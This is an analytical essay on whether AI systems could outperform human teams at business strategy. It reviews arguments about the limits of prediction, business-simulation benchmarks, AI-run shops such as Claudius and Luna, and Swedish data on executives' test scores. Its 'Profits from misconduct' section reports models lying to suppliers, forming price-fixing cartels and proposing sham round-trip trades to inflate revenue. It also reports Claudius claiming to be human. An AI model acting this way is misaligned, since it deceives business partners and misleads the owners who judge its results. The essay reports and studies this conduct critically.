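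However, a good enough strategist can acquire resources. If the operator started with $1 million and doubled its money every year, it would have more than $8 billion after 13 years. That growth rate is extraordinary, and the next section considers whether better strategy could sustain anything close to it. Even at that rate, people would have more than a decade to notice the operator's growing wealth.

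Another reply to benwr is that if the humans in the comparison can use AI too, each improvement in AI raises the standard, and an agent might never pass it however powerful it became. In the extreme case where every management team had its own copy of the adviser version, the operator would lose much of its lead over them without becoming any less able. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, similarly holds that a rogue agent's chance of gaining control of the world depends mostly on how its capabilities compare with those of other agents.

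Benwr doesn't object to a standard that moves. He says human strategic capacity changes anyway, and gives the example of crowdfunding, which let people coordinate in ways they previously couldn't. He accepts that people could in principle stay ahead of AI by continuing to improve their abilities, but this isn't his main hope, because an AI could adopt many of the same improvements. The exceptions he gives are changes to people themselves, such as brain implants and genetic enhancement.

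People in powerful positions can also be dangerous without unusual ability. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a summary of Sotala's chapter, points out that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they were authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal. The people most able to exploit an AI strategist may therefore be those who already hold power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* examines how one person or a small group could seize a country using AI that is skilled at strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. It identifies heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the most likely to try. The AI would need no money or ambitions of its own in such a plot, so an adviser as good at politics as the business-only system is at business could be enough.

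## The view that strategy leaves little room to outdo humans

Benwr's warning assumes that a machine could be much better at strategy than the best groups of people. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that this is doubtful. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and visual design, among other things, but to benefit much less from its abilities when setting the long-term direction of a company or country. If they are right, even the best possible business-only system might barely outperform a good human team.

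### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman classify goals as short-term or long-term by how soon anyone can judge the work. An engineer designing a bridge has a short-term goal, even though the bridge may stand for a century, because other engineers can test how much load the design will bear before anyone builds it. Picking shares for the highest return next week is also a short-term goal. A chief executive has a long-term goal, because nobody can assess a strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Another long-term goal is raising a company's market value over ten years.

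Long-term results depend on many people, who are hard to predict. Barak and Edelman compare this with weather forecasting, in which small errors in the initial measurements grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose the error doubles every day. Halving the initial error then keeps the forecast useful for one more day, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days. Once the forecast is no longer useful, a supercomputer does no better than someone who looks up the average temperature for the date.

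Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters not to waste time on "clocklike" questions, which a rule of thumb can answer, or on "cloud-like" ones, which defeat even the best statistical models. Extra ability helps only with the questions in between. Barak and Edelman think engineering, law and medicine are in this middle range, while much of what chief executives and politicians decide is too unpredictable. They also point to Swedish army test scores, on which doctors did better than the heads of large companies, though Edelman later conceded that this point "might be the weakest" in the essay.

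Barak and Edelman, like Lee, expect slow feedback to make strategy hard for AI to learn. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a reward for good results, so it learns little from attempts that never produce one. If each step had a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts would survive 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 would survive 1,000. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try a different move, but a company that has driven away its customers can't start the year again. Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

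### The AI adviser and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two ways AI might help run a company. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and makes suggestions, but humans decide. The adviser has to explain how each suggestion would improve something people can measure. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the board could check every few months whether the share was growing.

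In the second, an AI chief executive chooses a long-term strategy that, like a chess engine's queen sacrifice, has no short explanation. If the opponent has 35 possible replies at each turn and the engine has one answer to each, justifying the sacrifice three turns deep would take 35³, or 42,875, lines of play. The company would benefit only if it followed the strategy to the end, so its board would have to trust the AI blindly.

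Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such elaborate strategies work outside games, because unforeseen events soon make most planned moves and countermoves irrelevant. They also doubt that sensible boards would trust an AI blindly, since people often disagree about how well even a human chief executive has done.

These two cases resemble the adviser and operator versions of the business-only system, but they also differ in whether people can follow the reasoning.

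| | People can follow the reasoning | People can't follow the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser version | The board can judge each suggestion (Barak and Edelman's AI adviser) | The board has to trust the system or ignore it |
| Operator version | People can review its decisions and overrule it | People have to trust it with the whole firm (their AI chief executive) |

If nearly all good strategies have an explanation that people can follow, a company can get most of the benefit of an AI by using it as an adviser, and has little reason to hand over control. Barak and Edelman add that checking an answer is generally easier than finding it, so a complex system could justify its plans to a much simpler checker. But a business strategy can be wrong even when the case for it is clear and convincing.

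### Humans with AI tools

By the time anyone could build a powerful AI strategist, its human opponents would have AI engineers and analysts. Barak and Edelman therefore think the contest that matters is between an AI with long-term goals and humans who use AI for short-term ones. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI staff, the other run entirely by AI. The firms differ only in who is chief executive, the job in which Barak and Edelman expect AI's advantage to be smallest. In a reply to a commenter, Barak says an AI chief executive "would not dominate" a human one as chess programs dominate human players, though he isn't claiming it would be worse.

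The definition of the ten-year contest doesn't specify what tools the human team may use. Against a team with only spreadsheets, the business-only system might win through quicker pricing and better contracts. If the team had AI tools for pricing and contracts, the system would have to win on judgement. The same system could therefore be superhuman against the first team but not the second.

Chess is a discouraging precedent for humans working with AI. In the 1990s and 2000s, humans teamed with engines consistently beat engines playing alone, but human advice no longer helps, and Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero. One commenter suspects that companies could go the same way, with the AI gradually taking over the main role from the human it advises.

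Barak responds to such worries by saying that people choose leaders less for their intelligence than for how much they seem to share the public's interests, so an AI might have to be much better than a human to get the job. This might keep a person in the post, but it wouldn't ensure that the person contributed anything to the strategy.

### AI as normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan, who use the title *AI as Normal Technology* for both a 2025 essay and their newsletter, argue that many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the technology itself. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they compare AI to electricity and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". *Existential and/or Normal Technology* finds the central disagreement in one of the essay's diagrams, which it interprets as showing that people who expect superintelligence assume more capable systems will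 inevitably be more powerful, while Kapoor and Narayanan think this depends on institutions, incentives and regulation.

The operator version can use its skill only if a bank opens an account for it, courts enforce its contracts and employees follow its instructions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that a system can't remove such limits by improving its own design.

The essay also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Its reason in the case of forecasting is close to Barak and Edelman's, that some error is unavoidable and the best people are already near the minimum. A critic's reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that events have already disproved these predictions or soon will. The business-only system needs both abilities, so the test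 results in the next section are some of the best evidence on whether it could exist.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, Narayanan also raises an objection specific to business. He isn't convinced that an AI could be superhuman at running a company, even in theory, because success in business means having an edge over competitors, and an AI that everyone can copy gives nobody an edge.

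This is a good reason to doubt that the owners of such a system would stay ahead for long, unless they kept the only copy, but it gives little reason to think humans could keep up. Chess players who all used the same engine would have no advantage over one another, but a player without one would lose to them.

In her reply, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, similarly suggests that people might become chief executives only on paper, forced to let AI make all the decisions because every other company was doing so. Narayanan agrees that the world is heading that way, but expects it to take decades and compares it to companies' dependence on the internet. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects that there would be nothing normal about a world in which chief executives left most big decisions to AI. In response, a commenter suggests that chief executives might instead rely on many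 narrow tools, each helping with part of the strategy. In that case, companies might depend on AI for strategy without anyone building a business-only system.

Narayanan expects progress to be slow partly because AI will often have to learn from real work in real organisations, where mistakes are expensive. He says he would substantially change his views if AI companies rapidly began letting their systems lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money. Cotra is less reassured by slow adoption across the economy because she is more concerned about where the first explosive effects might appear. A system that outperforms humans only at business would need just one firm to adopt it to produce such effects.

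Kapoor and Narayanan still defended their main thesis in May 2026 but stressed that their argument about jobs differs from their argument about misuse. New technology changes jobs slowly because companies have to build products and reorganise work, whereas an attacker can cause harm without waiting for either. An operator version that founded its own firm could also avoid part of the delay, since it would have no existing organisation to change.

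### How close people are to the limit

Prediction has limits, but people may still be far from them. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that predicting further ahead can take exponentially more data, and that this problem also affects predictions about societies, but he concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. Barak and Edelman's own figures on weather forecasting fit both points. Accuracy falls sharply as forecasts extend further ahead, but it has improved significantly with better technology.

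In Sotala's account of expertise, experts seldom work through every option, because they recognise what kind of situation they are in. This suggests a kind of strategist that the comparison between adviser and chief executive mostly leaves out. In one of Sotala's examples, a lieutenant fighting a kitchen fire ordered his crew out of the house because something felt wrong, and the floor then collapsed. The fire was in the basement, which he hadn't known existed. He had noticed that the room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire and that water had little effect, but at first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

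An AI that had studied thousands of price wars might similarly recognise the start of one without being able to explain how. Barak and Edelman can't rule out an AI chief executive with superhuman "gut feeling", but they saw no evidence for one in the AI systems of 2022. Such an AI would not need the elaborate chains of moves that they think would fail because of chaos, though its board would still have to trust it.

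Good intuition requires feedback. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions in which experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters do well, while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and people who select staff do badly. A chief executive has to do much of the same work as the second group.

Their results may be poor because the outcomes are too random for anyone to predict, as Barak and Edelman would expect, or because people get too little feedback to learn from. If the second explanation is right, an AI that ran a thousand firms at once could learn far more than any executive does in a career, although it would still have to wait years for the results of its longest plans.

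In the comments on Barak and Edelman's essay, Vanessa Kosoy disputes the comparison with chaotic systems. The starting point of such a system stops mattering over time if the system stays within a fixed range of conditions, as the weather roughly does. But economies accumulate wealth and technology, so what someone builds today can still matter in fifty years. Barak replies that the future consists of a predictable part, for which a simple rule is enough, and a chaotic part that is noise. Kosoy answers that slow and fast processes affect one another, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work backwards to what to do now. For example, a firm that knows a country's population is ageing can start training nurses without predicting next year's sales. It is unclear how much better a machine could be at this than a good human planner.

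### Small advantages over many decisions

A firm can win without seeing far ahead if it is slightly better at a large number of decisions. Suppose the business-only system and a human team each make 100 independent, equally important decisions over ten years. The system has a 55% chance of getting each one right, and the team has a 50% chance. The system would make more right decisions than the team about 74% of the time, the same number 4% of the time and fewer 22% of the time. With 1,000 decisions each, it would make more right decisions about 99% of the time.

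Suppose that each good decision multiplies a firm's value by 1.1 and each bad one divides it by 1.1. With 50 good decisions and 50 bad ones, the human team's firm ends up where it started. With 55 good and 45 bad, the system's firm is worth 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as much. A system with a five-point advantage would therefore usually win the contest, and by a wide margin if each decision matters this much. If each decision changed the value by only 1%, the lead would be about 10%.

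Even the larger lead produces far less growth than the previous section's example, in which the operator doubled its money every year. Doubling every year for ten years multiplies the money by 1,024, and to achieve this with the same 100 decisions, the system would have to get at least 87 right. It could therefore be the best manager in the world and still take far longer than 13 years to turn $1 million into $8 billion.

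The example also assumes that the decisions are independent, but a single choice, such as which market to enter, may determine how hundreds of later ones turn out. If everything depended on one decision, the system would beat the team 27.5% of the time, lose 22.5% of the time and tie the other half. The team could also narrow the system's lead by using AI tools. If these raised its success rate to 54%, the system would be ahead after 100 decisions only 53% of the time and behind 42%.

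Strategy also involves more than prediction. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay points out that being one step ahead of an opponent is often enough. A firm that can respond to a price cut within an hour has an advantage over one whose managers need two weeks to agree, even if neither can forecast next year's demand. Copies of one AI might keep a thousand branches following the same plan, and a system that constantly watched its rivals could act as soon as one of them borrowed too much.

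Barak and Edelman could answer that the human firm would use AI for all these tasks too. But the firm would lose some of that speed with every decision its chief executive insisted on approving, and delegating more decisions to AI would make it more like the firm run by AI.

### What has changed since 2022

Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings. That is no longer true. Developers now use it to train language models in mathematics, programming and multi-step computer tasks. However, a computer can quickly check the results of most of these tasks, and Barak and Edelman expected AI to do best at this kind of work. The progress therefore does not show that reinforcement learning can produce a good strategist.

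AI systems can also work unaided for much longer than they could in 2022. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't reported checking whether the agents had copied existing code. They still thought the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. But building an operating system is a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense, however long it takes, because programmers can test the system as soon as it is finished.

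Training an AI to pursue long-term goals may be easier than they supposed. According to one view in the comments, almost all long-term tasks give plenty of early feedback to someone who knows what to look for. The owner of a new shop, for instance, can see within weeks whether customers return. But early signs can mislead, because a firm that cuts its research budget will look more profitable for a year or two.

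The contest between a human chief executive with AI staff and a firm run entirely by AI is still a thought experiment. Barak and Edelman also called for research on how noise and unpredictability affect reinforcement learning in simple and complex models. Their case would be supported if the complex models' lead disappeared as the environment became less predictable. If the lead lasted, it would suggest that better strategists can still gain an advantage in an unpredictable market.

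## How well AI systems do at business and strategy

Nobody has run the ten-year contest, whether or not the humans could use AI. Researchers have had language models run simulated companies for up to 500 days and a few real shops for some months. Others have tested parts of a manager's job, such as forecasting, persuasion and individual professional tasks.

### Simulated companies

In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had AI models run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with no customers and $1 million, and the model's score is the cash the company has at the end. Each week the model can change prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales, cancellations and complaints. Competitors keep raising the quality that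 customers expect.

Sixteen models had three runs each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best run of any model, ending with $12.6 million, but it went bankrupt in one of its other two. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in both others. Claude Opus 4.8 ended its best run with $2.4 million, and no other model finished any run with more money than it started with. A fixed rule with no AI made $15.8 million. It kept its prices constant, aimed its advertising at a few groups of customers, and adjusted its computing capacity to recent use.

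This comparison favors the rule, because Chen and colleagues searched through different settings of the rule and reported the best. If they had tried 100 settings and luck alone decided every result, the best of the 100 would have beaten the best of a model's three runs 97% of the time. The rule's result shows that steady management could have earned more than any model did, but not that a manager would have found the right settings on the first try.

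No humans took part. Chen and colleagues estimate that the company could have ended with as much as $2.2 billion, but that assumes charging each group of customers the most it would pay, which no manager could know in advance. In a 50-day version, no model they tested made a profit. A human founder might not have either, since a subscription business has to spend money to find customers before they pay.

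*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar 500-day simulation in which eight firms, each run by a different AI model and starting with $500,000 in cash, competed for the same customers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gained $116,940 on average, Sol gained $98,440 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max gained $8,040. The other five models lost money. A fixed rule, chosen after a search across 75 simulated worlds, lost $47,300 on average, which was less than any of those five lost. Astra's gain was about 23% of its starting cash, or roughly 17% a year. A human owner would be pleased with that return, but it is far short of doubling the money every year.

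Astra came first, but Sol may have been better at improving its lead over its rival, which decides the ten-year contest. Yan and colleagues reran each market, replacing one of the models with the fixed rule. Compared with the rule, Astra left its own firm $116,360 better off and the average rival $50,050 better off, so its lead improved by $66,310. Sol left its own firm $131,550 better off and the average rival $31,600 worse off, so its lead improved by $163,150. Astra kept its stock and unused capacity low, while Sol spent more on marketing and won more orders. These averages come from only three sets of market conditions, and the effects on rivals varied considerably between them.

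The clearest wins over a fixed rule come from *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026), a simulated coffee trade in which AI models ran two farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days. Each model under test ran one roaster, which started with $7,000, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually ran the other five firms. Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 on average and Astra $14,369, compared with $3,163 for a rule-based roaster. Three of the eight models did worse than the rule. Each model had only three runs, and Sonnet 5.5's results varied by several thousand dollars, so its lead over Astra may be luck, but its lead over the rule is less likely to be. A more expensive model wasn't necessarily a better manager. Claude Opus 5.5 cost nearly four times as much to run as Sonnet 5.5 and earned about a third as much.

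### A harder comparison

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models with strategies designed by experts, which are a higher standard than a crude rule. Each model ran a shop that bought goods from suppliers and sold them to businesses in other countries, using real listings from the online marketplace Alibaba.com. It had to obtain permits, answer buyers' questions and cope with changing tariffs. Starting with $80,000, the most successful model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ended with an average of $188,488 over ten runs. The best expert strategy reached $436,195 using only information that the models could also see, so Gemini's profit was about 30% of that strategy's. Just over half of all the models' runs lost money, and only four models avoided a loss in every run.

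This is the best available evidence on how models compare with skilled people, though it is indirect. Human experts who understood the market could follow the same strategy or improve on it, so the models probably performed well below the best human team in this simulation. But the experts worked for the group that built the simulation, and a team new to it might have done much worse. Pan and colleagues ran their tests before Astra and Sonnet 5.5 were available.

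Although a model that loses to a human-written script is worse than the best people, one that beats such a script may still be worse than a good team. Astra's and Sonnet 5.5's wins in the coffee trade therefore don't show that they are superhuman at business.

A shop run by a weaker AI model can lose more money than a shop with no manager. In *KiranaBench* (2026), a simulation of 30 days in a neighbourhood shop in India, a scripted shopkeeper earned 103,434 rupees and a shop that nobody managed lost 114,995. Qwen3.8, the model with the best average result, earned 13,683 rupees, about an eighth of the shopkeeper's profit. OpenAI's gpt-oss lost an average of 193,411 rupees, because a model that keeps ordering stock has to pay for goods it can't sell. Google's Gemma 4 made 37,226 rupees in one run and lost 40,762 in another. These models are free to download and less capable than the leading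 commercial ones, so the results are a poor guide to how Astra would run the shop.

The best-known test of this kind is Vending-Bench, from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs. In the current version, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, though this figure does not come from a person playing the game. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, about an eighth of that estimate.

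Opus 5 later finished with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That result isn't directly comparable, because Opus 5 was competing with two other models for customers. Chen and colleagues also point out that another language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench, and that it may reward promises no real supplier would believe.

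### Profits from misconduct

A simulation can also reward behaviour that would get a real firm into trouble. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model lied to a supplier, claiming that another distributor had quoted a lower price. The model also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less.

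Making a competitor dependent is a recognisable business strategy, so the plan is some evidence of skill. But the ten-year contest takes place under real laws, and a cartel that looks profitable after one simulated year might be ruinous over ten if a member confessed or a regulator read its emails.

Sugiura and colleagues studied a form of accounting fraud that requires two firms. If one coffee roaster sells a rival $1,000 of coffee and then buys it back for $1,000, both can report $1,000 of revenue, though neither has gained anything. When the researchers gave both roasters a revenue target, Astra proposed trades of this kind at inflated prices. Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, but other models often accepted. An owner who judged these firms by revenue would have been badly misled about their managers' performance.

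Good results don't always depend on breaking rules. Business Arena fines shops that trade without the necessary permits, and several of the more successful models paid little or nothing. Fable 5 paid no fines, and Sol paid less than $100 on average. MiniMax M2.5, which made the least money, paid an average of $51,750, nearly two-thirds of its starting capital.

### Real shops

In 2025 Anthropic, with help from Andon Labs, put a version of Claude called Claudius in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual products but bad at nearly everything else a shopkeeper does. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

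A second phase with newer models and better tools made a profit, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, though legal problems and manipulation by customers continued. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* also manipulated Claudius when it ran a vending machine in their newsroom. They persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. The machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

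Most shops don't have customers who trick the manager for fun, but suppliers, tenants and business partners also look for weaknesses. They have more to gain than a free PlayStation, so a system that newsroom staff could talk into bankrupting its shop would not last ten years in business.

In April 2026, Andon Labs began a larger experiment by opening Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. Luna had a $100,000 budget and control of the shop's banking, accounts, purchasing, prices and staff rota, which are most of the powers of the operator version. It interviewed and hired staff, and it found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, but the founders of Andon Labs thought this unlikely.

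The founders were right. After five months, just over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Anthropic's bill for the AI was about the same. Sales averaged roughly $130 a day. Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The rent was $7,500 a month, nearly twice the shop's average monthly sales.

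Many of Luna's mistakes were elementary:

- It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few staff for busy weekends.
- It charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25.
- It put no price tags on the products and apparently didn't tell the staff the prices, so customers had to ask it by phone, according to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026).
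- It dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of a policy that it had written and then forgotten, as Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports.

Luna also had a good deal of human help. Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits and legally employs the staff. Its team handles issues such as pay when Luna cancels a shift, and etailment reports that the team has stepped in several times because Luna overlooked employment law. Luna described to Sherwood News a board of advisers at Andon Labs who help with certain things.

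Andon Labs didn't open a second shop with a human manager for comparison, and many new shops lose money in their first five months, so the losses alone prove little. The forgotten policy and the missing price tags are stronger evidence of poor management, because a competent shopkeeper would not have made those mistakes in any market. Andon Labs also intended to switch to better models as they came out, so the results may not describe any one model. Axel Backlund of Andon Labs said that Luna could do each necessary task individually, but that making a profit might require something more strategic.

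### Single tasks and whole firms

Tests of professional work support Backlund's distinction. In 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, which tests models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief. Experts then compare the results with a professional's work without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the tasks. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published a month later, measures how often a client would accept an AI's work on a whole freelance project. The best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

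Both results are out of date because models have improved greatly since then. The gap between them still matters because the two tests came out within weeks of each other. It is partly due to the many freelance projects that involved video, design or 3D modelling, which language models handled poorly. It is also partly due to length, since whole projects are longer and give an AI more chances to make mistakes.

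Even a perfect score on GDPval would not show that a model could run a firm. Chen and colleagues describe the benchmark's tasks as one-shot deliverables, meaning the model's involvement ends when it hands over the work. Someone else has already chosen the task, collected the documents and set the standard. If a model wrote an excellent study of the market for electric delivery vans, a manager would still have to decide whether the study was worth paying for, whether to believe it, what to cut to afford the vans, and when to give up if customers didn't come.

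Errors also build up over a long chain of tasks, but a good manager doesn't need a perfect record because most mistakes can be fixed. Tests of single tasks don't measure this ability to recover. In one run of Business Arena, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had no cash left by day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock, some of which hardly anyone wanted. It sold off the slow-moving goods, stopped advertising and reset its prices, which freed enough money to keep the shop going.

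Business Arena also shows that a model's skill at one task can be a poor guide to how well it runs a business. Opus 4.8 turned 84% of buyers' enquiries into orders, the highest rate of any model, but its shop did poorly overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro converted only 57% but made the most money, because it used more of its capital and earned higher margins.

The adviser version needs a different kind of test, because its success depends on how people use its advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2023) reports one of the few controlled trials. The researchers gave some of 640 small business owners in Kenya an AI mentor built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered questions over WhatsApp. On average, the mentor made no measurable difference to their business results. It improved results for owners who had been doing well before the trial and worsened them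 for those who had been struggling.

GPT-4 is now very old, so the trial doesn't show how good current models' advice is. But the split between strong and weak businesses could persist with a better model. An owner has to decide which problems to ask about and which suggestions to follow, and a poor manager may choose badly from a list of sensible ideas. An AI that advises a board would have to be good enough to help even a board that used it badly, or else it would need a board that used it well.

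### Forecasting and persuasion

AI is much closer to the best humans in some of the skills a manager uses, such as forecasting. In 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, for the first time. This is evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about political forecasting, but one tournament isn't conclusive, because the winner of a large field usually needs some luck as well as skill.

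Winning a forecasting tournament also requires only part of what a chief executive has to do. The organisers choose the questions, and the answers become known within months. A chief executive has to notice that a question matters before anyone asks it, and has to predict the effects of the company's own actions. If a retailer cuts its prices, for example, its rivals may do the same, and it may not get the extra sales it expected. A forecaster rarely has this problem, because an estimate of who will win an election hardly ever changes the result.

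The evidence on persuasion is stronger because it includes a direct comparison with human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations show that the effect extends to what people do with their money. They don't quite refute Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about persuasion, because that prediction concerned acts against people's own interests, and donors may be glad to have given to a good cause.

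This skill would help the business-only system sell, recruit and raise funds. It is less clear how much it would help in a long business relationship, where the other side can check claims, consult a lawyer and remember past deceptions. A manager also needs to be hard to persuade, which Claudius shows is a separate ability.

### Poker and Diplomacy

AI has overtaken strong human players in some games that involve hidden information and rivals. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker over 10,000 hands. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, which is a strong result but not a superhuman one.

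Cicero is the closer precedent for business, because it had to win people's cooperation in ordinary language while planning against them. But both programs had advantages that a manager lacks:

- **Fixed rules.** No poker player can add a card to the deck, but a company can invent a product that makes its competitors' factories worthless.
- **Quick feedback.** A hand of poker is over in minutes, not years.
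- **Repeated play.** Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself a vast number of times. Playing the ten-year contest 10,000 times, one after another, would take 100,000 years.

Simulated companies provide all three, which helps explain why simple rules do so well in them. Yan and colleagues' rule involves no understanding of customers, but its designers could try out candidates in dozens of worlds before choosing it. Developers could train language models in the same way. Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost $265 in computing. At that rate, a simulated decade would cost about $1,900. Pan and colleagues have already suggested training future models on records of which decisions made or lost money.

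A model with that training might soon beat every script. It might still be unable to run a real firm, because it might have learned only how the simulated customers behave. A business simulation also leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of, and a firm that lasts ten years will almost certainly face something they missed. It would be cheaper to have experienced managers run the existing simulations, both with and without AI tools. No such group has been tested in any of the six business simulations, so they don't yet provide a direct comparison between AI and human managers.

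### How close any system comes

| Part of the definition | Closest evidence | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human team over ten years | Simulations of up to 500 days, without human players | Unmeasured |
| Outperform a simple fixed rule | Astra did in Yan and colleagues' market, and Astra and Sonnet 5.5 did in the coffee trade | Reached in some simulations |
| Match a strategy that experts designed | The best of 15 models made about 30% of the profit in Pan and colleagues' simulation | Not reached by those models; unmeasured for newer ones |
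| Succeed in any line of business | Each simulation covers one trade | Unmeasured |
| Run a real firm profitably | Claudius made money in its second phase, while Andon Market lost nearly 40% of its budget | Reached only in a small office shop |
| Run a firm without human help (operator version) | Andon Labs employs Luna's staff and has corrected its legal mistakes | Not reached |
| Improve a board's decisions (adviser version) | No average gain in the Kenyan trial, which used GPT-4 | Unmeasured for current models |
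| Predict events | First AI win in a seasonal Metaculus Cup | Reached in one tournament, on questions that others chose |
| Persuade people | AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers | Reached in those tests; unmeasured in long business relationships |
| Resist manipulation | Customers talked Claudius into selling at a loss and giving away stock | Not reached by Claudius; unmeasured for the newest models |
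| Be average or worse at most other work | Leading models excel at mathematics and programming | Not matched, because present systems have nearly the opposite profile |

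## What exceptional people show about ability and power

Sceptics about AI strategists point out that the cleverest people have not taken over the world. Others reply that a few adventurers conquered empires with tiny forces. How relevant either observation is to the business-only system depends on what these people were good at and what else helped or hindered them.

### The test scores of chief executives

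Sweden used to test nearly all its young men for military service, so researchers can look up how future chief executives scored at 18 or 19. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues did this in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017) for men born between 1951 and 1980. Each man took a written reasoning test and received a cognitive score from 1 to 9. Psychologists also interviewed those who scored at least 5 and rated their leadership potential on the same scale.

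| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Average earnings (thousand kronor a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
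| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |

A score of 5 is the middle of the scale, and each point is worth half a standard deviation. Barak and Edelman therefore put the heads of the largest firms at about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, higher than roughly 80% of men, and doctors at about 1.2, higher than roughly 88%. In a reply to a commenter, Barak argued that if more intelligence kept making people better at strategy, highly intelligent people should have a distinct advantage as chief executives, but they don't seem to.

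In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same military tests for 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies. The median head of a large company (at least 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion, in assets) scored above 83% of men in cognitive ability and above 92% in the psychologist's interview. Combining both scores with height, which also helps predict who becomes a chief executive, puts him in the top 5%.

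That still leaves more than 60,000 Swedish men with a better combination of traits. For every head of a large company, over 100 of these men worked in less senior management jobs. The median head of a large company earned more than 99.9% of the population, and the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay. Founders, many of whom had built successful businesses from nothing, scored slightly lower than the chief executives of companies without family owners.

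### What the averages leave out

The average score in an occupation partly reflects how people get into it. Medical schools select students largely by their grades, which keeps out nearly everyone who does badly in tests. A talented salesman can rise to the top job in his company without passing an exam. The higher average among doctors therefore doesn't show that intelligence is more useful in medicine than in management.

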